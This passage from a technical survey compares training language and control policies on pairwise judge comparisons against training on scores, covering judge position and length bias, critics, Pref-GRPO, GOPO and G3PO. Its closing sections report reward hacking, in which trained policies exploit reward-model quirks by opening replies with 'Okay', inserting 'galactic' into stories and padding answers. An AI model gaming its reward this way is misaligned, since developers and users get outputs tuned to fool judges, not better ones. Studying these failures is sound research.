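Errors near ties do less harm. Yu shows that the earlier results about stable policies still hold if the judge is right more than half the time on every pair and errs less often as the gap between the two responses widens. The Bradley–Terry judge meets both conditions. A response's credit can still change sign. Suppose a response narrowly beats 60% of what the policy writes and clearly loses to the other 40%. Its correct margin is 0.2, but if the judge guesses on close pairs, its margin becomes −0.4. This does little harm because the responses it narrowly beats are almost as good.

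A judge's preference for the first response shown cancels out on average if the order is unrelated to the responses' content. The expected update is then multiplied by 1 − β, because biased verdicts replace genuine ones, although Yu describes it as unchanged. The order in which the policy sampled the responses is random enough. But if software sorts them first, say by length, the bias favors the responses that the sort puts first and does not cancel out.

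Always showing a common opponent first is an intermediate case. The bias lowers every other response's average label by β, and more data does not remove this shift. Because the shift is the same for each of them, it acts like a constant baseline and does not change the direction of the expected gradient. However, it can interfere with rules that depend on the level of the labels, such as BRPO's filter for lopsided groups. If 15 responses face an equally good opponent that is always shown first, and β is 0.44, the chance that at least 13 of them lose is 16%, compared with 0.4% without the bias.

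A judge's consistent preference for length or style doesn't average out, because it depends on the response itself. If the preference is for length, training maximises a mix of the win margins for quality and length, and more labels only make the estimate of that mix more precise. For example, if length decides 20% of verdicts and quality decides the rest, a better but shorter answer still has an average label of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 against a worse, longer one. Between two equally good answers, the longer one gets 0.2. Length therefore matters more as the policy's responses become more similar in quality.

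Language model judges can strongly prefer longer summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four language models judged summaries of 200 science news articles, and the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs. After the experimenters held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original preference may have been legitimate, since a longer summary can include more facts.

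### A test with artificial errors

Yu tested several kinds of error on LunarLander by corrupting about 25% of the simulator's error-free labels, with ten runs per setting. The table shows the final return, with and without an additional network called a *critic*.

| Errors added | Comparisons alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Independent flips | 70 | 259 |
| Errors near ties | 258 | 261 |
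| Bias towards first position | 250 | 263 |
| Unsure verdicts go to first position | 249 | 263 |

Only independent flips did serious damage, and the damage varied widely between runs. But in Yu's simpler choice among five options, training on comparisons with 30% of labels flipped still found the best option in all 20 runs, except in the gamble where the best option usually loses.

The formulas do not fully explain why position bias had such a mild effect. In this test the first position won 72% of the time, which corresponds to a β of 0.44 in the table of errors. If position overrode the judge on a random 44% of pairs, the expected update would shrink to 56% of its size, almost as much as with independent flips. Something else must have reduced the effect of the position errors, perhaps that they occurred mostly on close pairs.

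### A critic trained on comparisons

The critic addresses a problem in tasks with many steps. Eight landing attempts start from the same state but soon diverge. By step 100, one craft may be hovering over the pad while another is tumbling. Comparing the attempts from that point on mostly reflects the situation each craft is already in, so it is little help in judging whether the next action is good.

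Yu's critic gives each state s a number V(s), learned by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same comparison labels. It predicts an average label of 2σ(V(s) − V(s')) − 1 for states s and s'. The algorithm subtracts this prediction from the actual label and averages the differences over the opponents. If V is 2 higher for one craft's state than for its opponent's, the predicted label is 0.76. A win then gives that craft a difference of only 0.24, while a loss gives it −1.76.

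Subtracting the critic's prediction leaves the expected update unchanged, as with any other baseline, because the prediction depends on the current states and the other attempts, which are independent of the action that the policy is about to sample. This requires training the critic only on earlier batches. If it were already trained on the current labels, its predictions would contain information about the current actions.

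The critic cannot identify which labels are wrong, so it cannot remove the randomness of the flips. But it learns from many comparisons, so the flips average out in its predictions. If 25% of labels are flipped, it learns that a state from which a craft always wins has an average label of 0.5. Subtracting that 0.5 removes the variation due to the states, which makes the effect of the actions easier to detect.

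The benefit was less consistent on Acrobot, in which a two-link arm has to swing upwards. With the critic, the average return was −86 without errors, −101 with independent flips and −142 with position bias. Yu had predicted that the critic's advantage would persist under position bias, but it was not significant in any of the six tests with correlated errors.

This critic would have no effect for a language model that treats a whole response as one action. All the responses start from the same prompt, so the two states are identical and the predicted label is always zero. A network that took the responses as input would not be a valid baseline. Yu also tried computing the advantage from a learned network instead of the observed labels. On HalfCheetah, this method learned fastest at first but ended at 798, compared with 1,481 for plain comparisons and 2,196 with the critic, because the policy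 exploited the network's errors.

### How often the order changes the verdict

Language-model judges are often sensitive to the order in which responses appear. When Zarei and colleagues required judges to choose between two summaries of matched length, swapping the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) reports reversal rates for four fairly small open models of 31% to 50% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, and 17% to 38% on the conversational benchmark MT-Bench.

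The favoured position also varies with the judge and the prompt. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, it was usually the one next to the article. With the article at the start of the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first, in both orders, for 52% of pairs and whichever came second for 1%. With the article at the end, the figures were 7% and 26%. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that 794 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 908 order-dependent comparisons favoured the second position and one favoured the first. The 72% in Yu's simulation matches a measurement for GPT-4o-mini in Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where the first answer won the majority of repeated verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. For GPT-4.1-mini it was 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. A developer therefore needs to test the particular judge and prompt before correcting for a bias in either direction.

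Judges can also change their verdicts when the order of the responses stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that two commercially hosted judges changed some verdicts between identical runs, even with random sampling turned off. These changes are closer to independent flips than the changes caused by swapping the order. Shaik and colleagues, however, repeated 100 comparisons in the same order and no verdict changed, while swapping the order changed 19 to 47 of them.

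It is less clear whether position mainly decides close pairs, as Yu's milder case assumes. Zarei and colleagues found that pairs with reversed verdicts were hardly more similar in wording or structure than the others. However, nearly all their summaries were close paraphrases, and similar wording does not guarantee similar quality. They suggest that judges rely on position when they cannot distinguish the candidates. Consistent with this, when a judge assessed each criterion separately, reversals were usually most common for informativeness, which required weighing different selections of facts.

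### Judging both orders

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a standard remedy for position bias, which is to judge each pair in both orders, keep the verdict if it is the same both times, and record a tie otherwise. This is the same as averaging the two labels. When the judge chooses by position alone, the labels are +1 and −1, so the bias cancels within the pair.

If the order was already random, judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls without increasing the expected label. It only reduces the noise, and spending the extra calls on different opponents does that too. Suppose position decides 30% of verdicts and the rest are correct. For a response that wins half its comparisons, the average of two labels has a variance of 0.7 if both calls use the same opponent and 0.5 if they use different ones. For a response that always wins, the variances are 0.21 and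 0.26. New opponents are therefore usually the better use of a limited number of calls, and the second order makes more sense once every pair in the group has been compared.

It may be possible to make the second call only for pairs where swapping the order would change the verdict. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these flips from a judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair that flips and one that does not, the classifier picked out the one that flips 62% to 85% of the time, depending on which of the four judges was used. They did not test how many calls this would save, and the method requires access to the judge's activations.

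Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A judge that always prefers the longer answer, for example, would be perfectly consistent. When Shaik and colleagues' judges chose the same answer in both orders on JudgeBench pairs, they were right only 60% to 69% of the time.

Letting the judge declare a tie can make its verdicts depend more on the order of the summaries. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to the ordinary prompt, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. Judges often chose a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other, which averages to half a win. The option worked better when the judge first analyzed each summary in writing and then compared them on one criterion at a time. Together, the analysis and the option reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with judging by criterion without either. But 51% to 67% of the comparisons were then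 ties in both orders, and only 9% to 29% had a consistent winner. That leaves few labels to train on, and dividing by each group's standard deviation would magnify their effect.

### Do judges compare better than they score?

In Yu's moon-landing test, the stronger of two judges was more accurate when comparing than when scoring. The table gives accuracy for both judges on 6,792 pairs, measured against the simulator's rewards, with ties counted as half right. The figures for comparing two at a time cover only 823 of those pairs.

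| Judge | Scoring | Ranking a group | Comparing two | Pairs with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

The stronger judge's accuracy corresponds to an average label of 0.11 with scores and 0.31 with rankings, so ranking provides about three times as much signal. Ties explain much of the difference, but even when the stronger judge's scores differed, they were right only about 61% of the time.

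In every format, the judge was close to chance on nearly tied pairs. Some of its apparent errors came from the simulator, which withholds the landing bonus while the engines are still firing slightly. The judge's instructions did not mention this rule, and in many of the attempts that ran out of time, the lander was already standing still on both legs.

Direct comparison was also more accurate than scoring on ordinary chat responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs by each method. Its scores tied on 59.8% of pairs and its comparisons on 3.9%. With ties counted as half right, accuracy was 60.5% for scores and 80.6% for comparisons. Where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, direct comparison picked a winner almost every time and was right in 78.5% of cases, so GPT-5 could evidently detect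 many differences that did not show up in its scores.

However, the advantage disappeared in a smaller test on groups of four, which are closer to the groups used in training. Landesberg had each method pick the best response and measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice it achieved. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, scoring achieved 26% and comparing every pair achieved 12%. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the figures were 80% and 69%, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. The samples are small, but the results are a reason to test a judge on whole groups before training with it.

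Style also sways judges more when they compare responses than when they score each one separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) rewrote responses that a judge had rejected to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing their facts. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two responses and in 9% when it scored them separately. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that comparing responses strengthens judges' preference for length and an authoritative tone.

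Part of the reason may be that judges rarely declare ties when they compare two responses. Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which both responses followed every formatting instruction, which was all the judge was supposed to assess. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly. A judge that picks a winner between equally good responses may base its choice on some other difference, such as a confident tone. The four judges in this study are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

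Scoring also has order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that reordering the criteria in a scoring rubric changes which response scores highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Scores also depend more than comparisons do on which judge gives them. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), one judge was enough to rank systems reliably by comparison, whereas scoring on MT-Bench needed five. The comparisons still favoured whichever system came first by 8.6 percentage points, so Anand used both orders.

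Training can remove most of the difference between a judge that scores responses and one that compares them. Song and colleagues tested their scoring judge against a comparing judge with the same base model and training data. Over two benchmarks, the scoring judge averaged 77.1% and the comparing judge 77.7%. Across a wider set of benchmarks, the scoring judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs, and averaging eight scores per response reduced this to 0.5%.

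Comparing responses therefore seems the better default for a general-purpose judge not trained to score, especially when the responses differ in ways that matter. But the choice also depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. A judge that is right 80% of the time but whose mistakes always favour confident answers may be worse for training than one that is right 70% of the time and errs at random.

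### Training with a language-model judge

Yu also trained a policy on a language model's rankings. The task, LunarLeft, is LunarLander with the added requirement that the craft finish on the left half of the pad. The simulator's usual reward ignores this requirement, but the instructions to the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, stated it. Every 20 steps, the judge ranked descriptions of the attempts still in progress.

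Before training, the judge picked the left landing in 98% of comparisons between a left and a right one, but in the first five runs, every attempt crashed. Early in training, nearly all comparisons are between two crashes. The descriptions left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so the judge could not tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

Yu added these details and did five more runs. Of the attempts that did not crash, 99% finished on the left, compared with 52% for a policy trained on the usual reward. The judge's verdicts had conveyed the requirement in every run. But only 27% of attempts landed, while 30% crashed and 43% ran out of time. When error-free labels replaced the verdicts, 92% landed.

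Yu attributes the gap to errors on nearly tied failures. The judge was right on 53% of close crash pairs, so its labels averaged only 0.06 in the correct direction. Errors near ties do little harm when a group also contains clear differences, but clear differences were rare early in this task. Even on clearly different crashes, the judge was right only 78% of the time. The attempts that ran out of time may have a different cause. If many of them were already standing on the pad with their engines still firing, as in Yu's earlier test, the judge had little basis for ranking them below a completed landing.

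## Experiments comparing win rates with scores

Switching from scores to win rates often changes several things at once. The judge compares responses instead of scoring them one at a time. The advantages depend on the responses' ranks instead of the sizes of the gaps between their scores. The advantages may also be on a different scale, which changes how far each update moves the policy. Writing-Zero and ArenaRL changed both the judge's task and how advantages were computed, so it is unclear how much of their gains came from using ranks. In studies that kept the judge fixed, the benefit of ranks alone has been small or absent.

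### Pref-GRPO: win rates for images

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, on about 5,000 prompts with 8 images per prompt. A judge compares every pair of images for the same prompt, and each image's reward is its share of wins. The paper also trains the same model with GRPO on scores from three reward models: HPSv2, CLIP and UnifiedReward. The table shows results on three benchmarks that test whether images match their prompts.

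| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 |
| Win rates (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 |

Pref-GRPO did best on all three benchmarks, beating the best score-trained model by 5.8 points on UniGenBench but by only 3.3 and 1.7 points on the other two. Wang and colleagues built UniGenBench and used the same procedure to write the training prompts, so the training data resembled this benchmark most closely. UniGenBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check each image against one to five requirements. In a sample of 400 checks, Gemini's results matched the majority judgment of five human annotators 83% of the time.

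#### The "illusory advantage"

Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of score training to what they call an *illusory advantage*. When a reward model gives similar images almost the same score, GRPO magnifies the tiny gaps by dividing by the standard deviation. Scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Training may then optimize the policy for differences that only reflect quirks of the reward model.

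This problem is real, but Pref-GRPO doesn't remove it, because it divides win rates by their standard deviation too. Four images in a strict order again get −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Wang and colleagues say that win rates help because they vary more within a group than scores do, but the division cancels this difference. They also argue that the gradient grows in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. It doesn't, because the scores' distances from the mean shrink along with σ.

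Ranks do change the treatment of outliers. If one image in a group of eight scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its GRPO advantage is about 2.65. With win rates and no ties, the top image gets 1.53, however far ahead it is. Ranks therefore reduce how strongly training reinforces an odd feature that occasionally earns an unusually high score.

#### The same scores, converted to win rates

Wang and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate the effect of using ranks from the effect of the judge. They scored each image with UnifiedReward, compared the scores pair by pair, and trained on the resulting win rates.

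| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Ranks account for 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on UniGenBench and 0.9 of the 3.3 on GenEval. The rest came with the switch to a pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, a version of UnifiedReward that reasons before it answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the reasoning rather than from comparing images.

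Converting the scores to win rates made a clearer difference to how the images looked. When the model trained directly on UnifiedReward scores, its images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style while the scores kept rising. The drift was much weaker with win rates computed from the same scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the relative objective is the main stabilising factor. They may be right about the dark images, though their evidence is mostly a set of examples, and the benchmark scores suggest that the judge matters more than the objective.

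The model trained on UnifiedReward scores averaged 3.14 on UnifiedReward in the final evaluation. The model trained on win rates computed from those scores averaged 3.20, and Pref-GRPO, which didn't use the scores in training, averaged 3.26. These results don't fit the idea that the main problem with score training was over-optimisation of the score, because the score-trained model should then have scored highest.

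Pref-GRPO tolerated some noise in the verdicts. When Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of them at random during training, the UniGenBench result fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the best score-trained model. Adding a CLIP score to the win rates raised the result from 69.5 to 70.0 but slightly lowered image quality. With eight images per prompt, comparing the images in pairs took 7 seconds per training step, while scoring them took 3.

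#### How much comes from comparing?

A judge that compares outputs can be more accurate than one that scores them individually, even when the two are otherwise similar. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) trained a scoring model and a comparing model for a system that generates driving scenes, both built on the same image encoder. The comparing model predicted preferences correctly on 95% of test pairs, and the scoring model on 91%.

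*Think Before You Score* (2026) uses separate scores to train image generators, partly because of the computation needed to compare every pair. It reports that Qwen3.5-9B gave inconsistent verdicts on 54.7% of pairs when the order changed. Its method still uses pairwise preferences to teach the reward model to tell similar images apart.

### Ranking the scores of a language reward model

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested ranks on language tasks without changing the judge. Its method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, keeps only the order of the scores from an ordinary reward model. The best response in a group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. These advantages are the centred ranks multiplied by two.

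The experiments compared GOPO with GRPO by training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise posts and hold conversations, using groups of eight answers. Skywork, an open reward model, supplied the scores in most runs, and QRM, another open reward model, supplied them for the smallest model's conversations. GPT-5 then compared answers from the GOPO and GRPO models after the same amount of training. It chose a winner on each of five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the answer that won most of the criteria won the comparison. The table gives GOPO's win rate, averaged here over three sampling temperatures.

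| Model | Summaries, all checkpoints | Summaries, last checkpoint | Chat, all checkpoints | Chat, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 55% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 4B | 53% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| 8B | 57% | 56% | 53% | 57% |

GOPO was ahead on average in every case, but usually not by much. Individual win rates ranged from 46% to 62%. GOPO also matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

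Some of GOPO's gain may come from the scale of its updates. In a group of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, so GOPO's advantages are typically about 1.3 times as large. An optimiser such as Adam largely cancels a constant factor, but the penalty for moving away from the reference model still becomes weaker relative to the reward. Choi and colleagues report that GOPO moved away from the reference model faster, so comparisons after the same number of steps are between policies at different distances from where they started. A GRPO run with advantages multiplied by 1.3 would show how much of the gain comes from using ranks.

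#### Ranks with a verifier

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) tested each way of computing advantages with two kinds of reward, one from a verifier that checks the final answer and one from a *process reward model*, which scores the steps of a solution. The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using groups of eight responses. The table gives the model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks, which was 28.0% before training.

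| Reward | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Verifier | 37.4% | 36.0% |

Ranks did slightly better with the learned scores and slightly worse with the verifier. Each figure comes from a single training run, so neither difference means much. There is still good reason to expect trouble with a verifier, because GOPO's formula has no rule for ties. If all eight answers are right, it still gives one of them an advantage of 2 and another −2. Comparison labels that allow ties would give all eight an advantage of zero.

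Pronesti and colleagues' method, G3PO, ranks answers by correctness first, uses the process reward model only to order answers with the same verdict, and gives tied answers the same rank. This raised average accuracy to 42.1%, compared with 39.5% for the best weighted sum of the two rewards under GRPO. Ranks are useful here because they make it easy to give one criterion strict priority over another, so a wrong answer can never receive more credit than a right one, however highly the process reward model scores its reasoning.

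Ranks also prevented some very large updates. Under GRPO, a single right answer among many wrong ones gets an advantage that grows with the group size, while G3PO's advantages never exceed 2. GRPO's gradient was more than twice its median size on 7% of steps and peaked at almost five times the median. G3PO's median gradient was slightly larger, but its gradient never reached twice that size.

### Error-free comparisons in control tasks

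Yu took every comparison from the simulator's true rewards, which removed differences between judges. GRPO used the returns themselves (the total future reward), with the same group size and the same credit for each time step. Yu also fitted a reward model to the comparisons and used its scores to train a policy with PPO. The table shows the average final return over ten runs.

| Task | Comparisons | GRPO on returns | Comparisons with critic | Reward model and PPO | Reward model's accuracy |
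|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 | 1,622 | 2,196 | 2,371 | 99% |
| Hopper | 1,881 | 1,914 | 2,114 | 1,827 | 100% |
| LunarLander | 262 | 252 | 258 | 205 | 70% |
| Acrobot | −128 | −129 | −86 | −208 | 80% |

Comparisons and GRPO did not differ significantly on any task, but this doesn't prove that they perform equally well. Yu had decided in advance to call them equivalent if the difference was clearly less than 10% of GRPO's improvement over a random policy, and only LunarLander met this standard. On the other tasks, results varied too much from run to run to tell whether the two were equivalent.

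PPO trained on the true rewards did far better on HalfCheetah than training on comparisons, with a return of 4,488. The lack of scores explains little of this gap, because GRPO had access to the returns and reached only 1,622. PPO also has a critic, but adding Yu's critic to the comparisons closed only part of the gap. On LunarLander, training on comparisons beat PPO, 262 to 235, and on Hopper the result was inconclusive.

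Assigning credit separately to each step mattered much more than the choice between scores and comparisons. In a shorter test on HalfCheetah with five runs, Yu first gave every step of an attempt credit for the result of the whole attempt. The return was 2 with GRPO and −39 with comparisons. With separate credit for each step, the returns were 1,123 and 1,094. Language model training methods that treat a response as one action can assign credit only to the whole response, whether they use scores or comparisons.

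#### Comparisons or a fitted reward model?

Yu's test trained the reward model on the same comparisons that the other approach used to train the policy directly. PPO also used a critic, so its closest counterpart is direct training on comparisons with a critic. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the reward model reproduced nearly all the comparisons, and Yu judged the two approaches comparable overall. On LunarLander, it reproduced only about 70% of them, and the policy trained on its scores was significantly worse than the one trained directly on comparisons.

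Developers can decide whether to use a reward model by checking how well it predicts the verdicts. If it predicts them well, using it has little downside and pools information from many comparisons. Otherwise, the comparisons contain something the model cannot represent, and training on them directly is safer.

Comparisons weren't consistently easier to tune either. Yu tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of update passes. On LunarLander, the worst combination achieved 89% of the best one's improvement with comparisons, 86% with GRPO and 54% with PPO. On Acrobot the order was reversed, with 74% for comparisons, 83% for GRPO and 92% for PPO.

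### Why direct optimisation falls short

Training on comparisons can work less well than training on scores simply because win rate is hard to optimise. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with their 2.8-billion-parameter model and two sets of human preference data. They trained a judge for each dataset, treated its preferences as the truth, and used it both to relabel the data and to measure the final win rate. For several methods they could also calculate the win rate that perfect optimisation would achieve.

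Imitating the preferred responses performed about as predicted. Standard RLHF, which is a form of win-rate optimisation in the theory, performed much worse than predicted. Errors in the reward model were apparently not the main reason, because replacing the reward model with the true judge made the results worse.

The effect of the penalty also departed from the theory, which predicts that a weaker penalty allows a higher win rate. On one dataset, a model trained for plain win rate with the true judge beat its starting point 52% of the time at β = 0.001, 67% at 0.01, 66% at 0.1 and 52% at 1. Across all runs, a better training loss correlated with a higher final win rate, while neither the penalty strength nor the type of judge had a significant effect.

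In their experiments, standard RLHF on reward-model scores reached a win rate of 63.7%, averaged over both datasets and four penalty strengths, compared with 59.8% for training on plain win rate with a learned pairwise judge. Part of this difference may be due to noise from opponents, because the win-rate method compared each response with a single sample from the original model, while RLHF used a score that did not depend on any opponent. Averaging over a group of opponents reduces this noise, so the result may not carry over to group-based training.

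### Do win rates prevent reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues present Pref-GRPO as a remedy for reward hacking, on the grounds that ranks ignore small differences in scores. But ranks can also create an illusory advantage, because they discard the size of a difference and keep its direction. Suppose eight images are equally good and a judge always prefers the darker of two. The darkest image wins all seven of its comparisons and gets the maximum advantage, even if the judge's preference is very slight. If a reward model instead gave dark images a bonus of 0.01 and training didn't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages would be tiny.

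Allowing ties would help, because a judge that rated all eight images equal would not reward darkness. A judge that is inconsistent on close pairs also does less damage, because its average labels for those pairs are near zero.

#### Hacking without exaggerated gaps

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) left out the division in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* and still found severe reward hacking, which suggests that inflated gaps are not its main cause. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters on scores from Bradley–Terry reward models, using groups of 16 responses. One version learned to reply to people seeking mental health support and another to write short stories.

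In both tasks the reward model's score kept rising while performance on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. The counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 after 200 steps. The writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

These habits came from the reward model's preferences, so a pairwise judge with the same preferences would reward them too. If stories with "galactic" reliably beat stories without it, training makes the word more common whether the judge outputs a score or picks a winner.

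#### Hacking with ranks

The GOPO experiments suggest that training on ranks can even make a policy optimize the reward model's scores more strongly. Throughout training, the policies trained on ranks had higher average reward-model scores than those trained on the scores themselves. GPT-5 usually preferred their answers too, so this was not harmful in those runs. But when the reward model is imperfect, a method that raises its scores faster may also lead the policy to exploit its flaws sooner.

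Pronesti and colleagues observed some reward hacking with ranks when they trained three times as long as usual. They compared G3PO with GRPO on the sum of the same two rewards.

| Method | Training length | Accuracy | Process reward score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Standard | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| GRPO | Three times as long | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Standard | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
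| G3PO | Three times as long | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

With both methods, answers became much longer and the process reward model scored them higher, but they were slightly less accurate. The effect was milder under G3PO, probably in large part because it always ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever their process reward scores. When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the process reward model alone determines their order, so reward hacking is still possible.

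#### Better judges and changing penalties

Improving the judge may help more than changing the form of its verdicts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking in policies trained with judges that answer without reasoning. Policies trained with judges that reason first kept improving according to gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that served as the standard. Their improvement was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly became much faster. This could mean that the policies had learned to write better answers, or that they had found a trick that fools both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b.

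Baldo and colleagues instead add penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of responses, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes a rule against at most one new habit. A judge then subtracts 0.5 from a response's reward for each rule the response breaks. This raised the final counselling result from 3.37 to 3.80 and the writing result from 54.8 to 60.5. Retraining the reward model on the habits they had found did not prevent hacking. A developer who trains on win rates could subtract similar penalties from each response's average label, but the right penalty size would differ because labels range only from −1 to 1.
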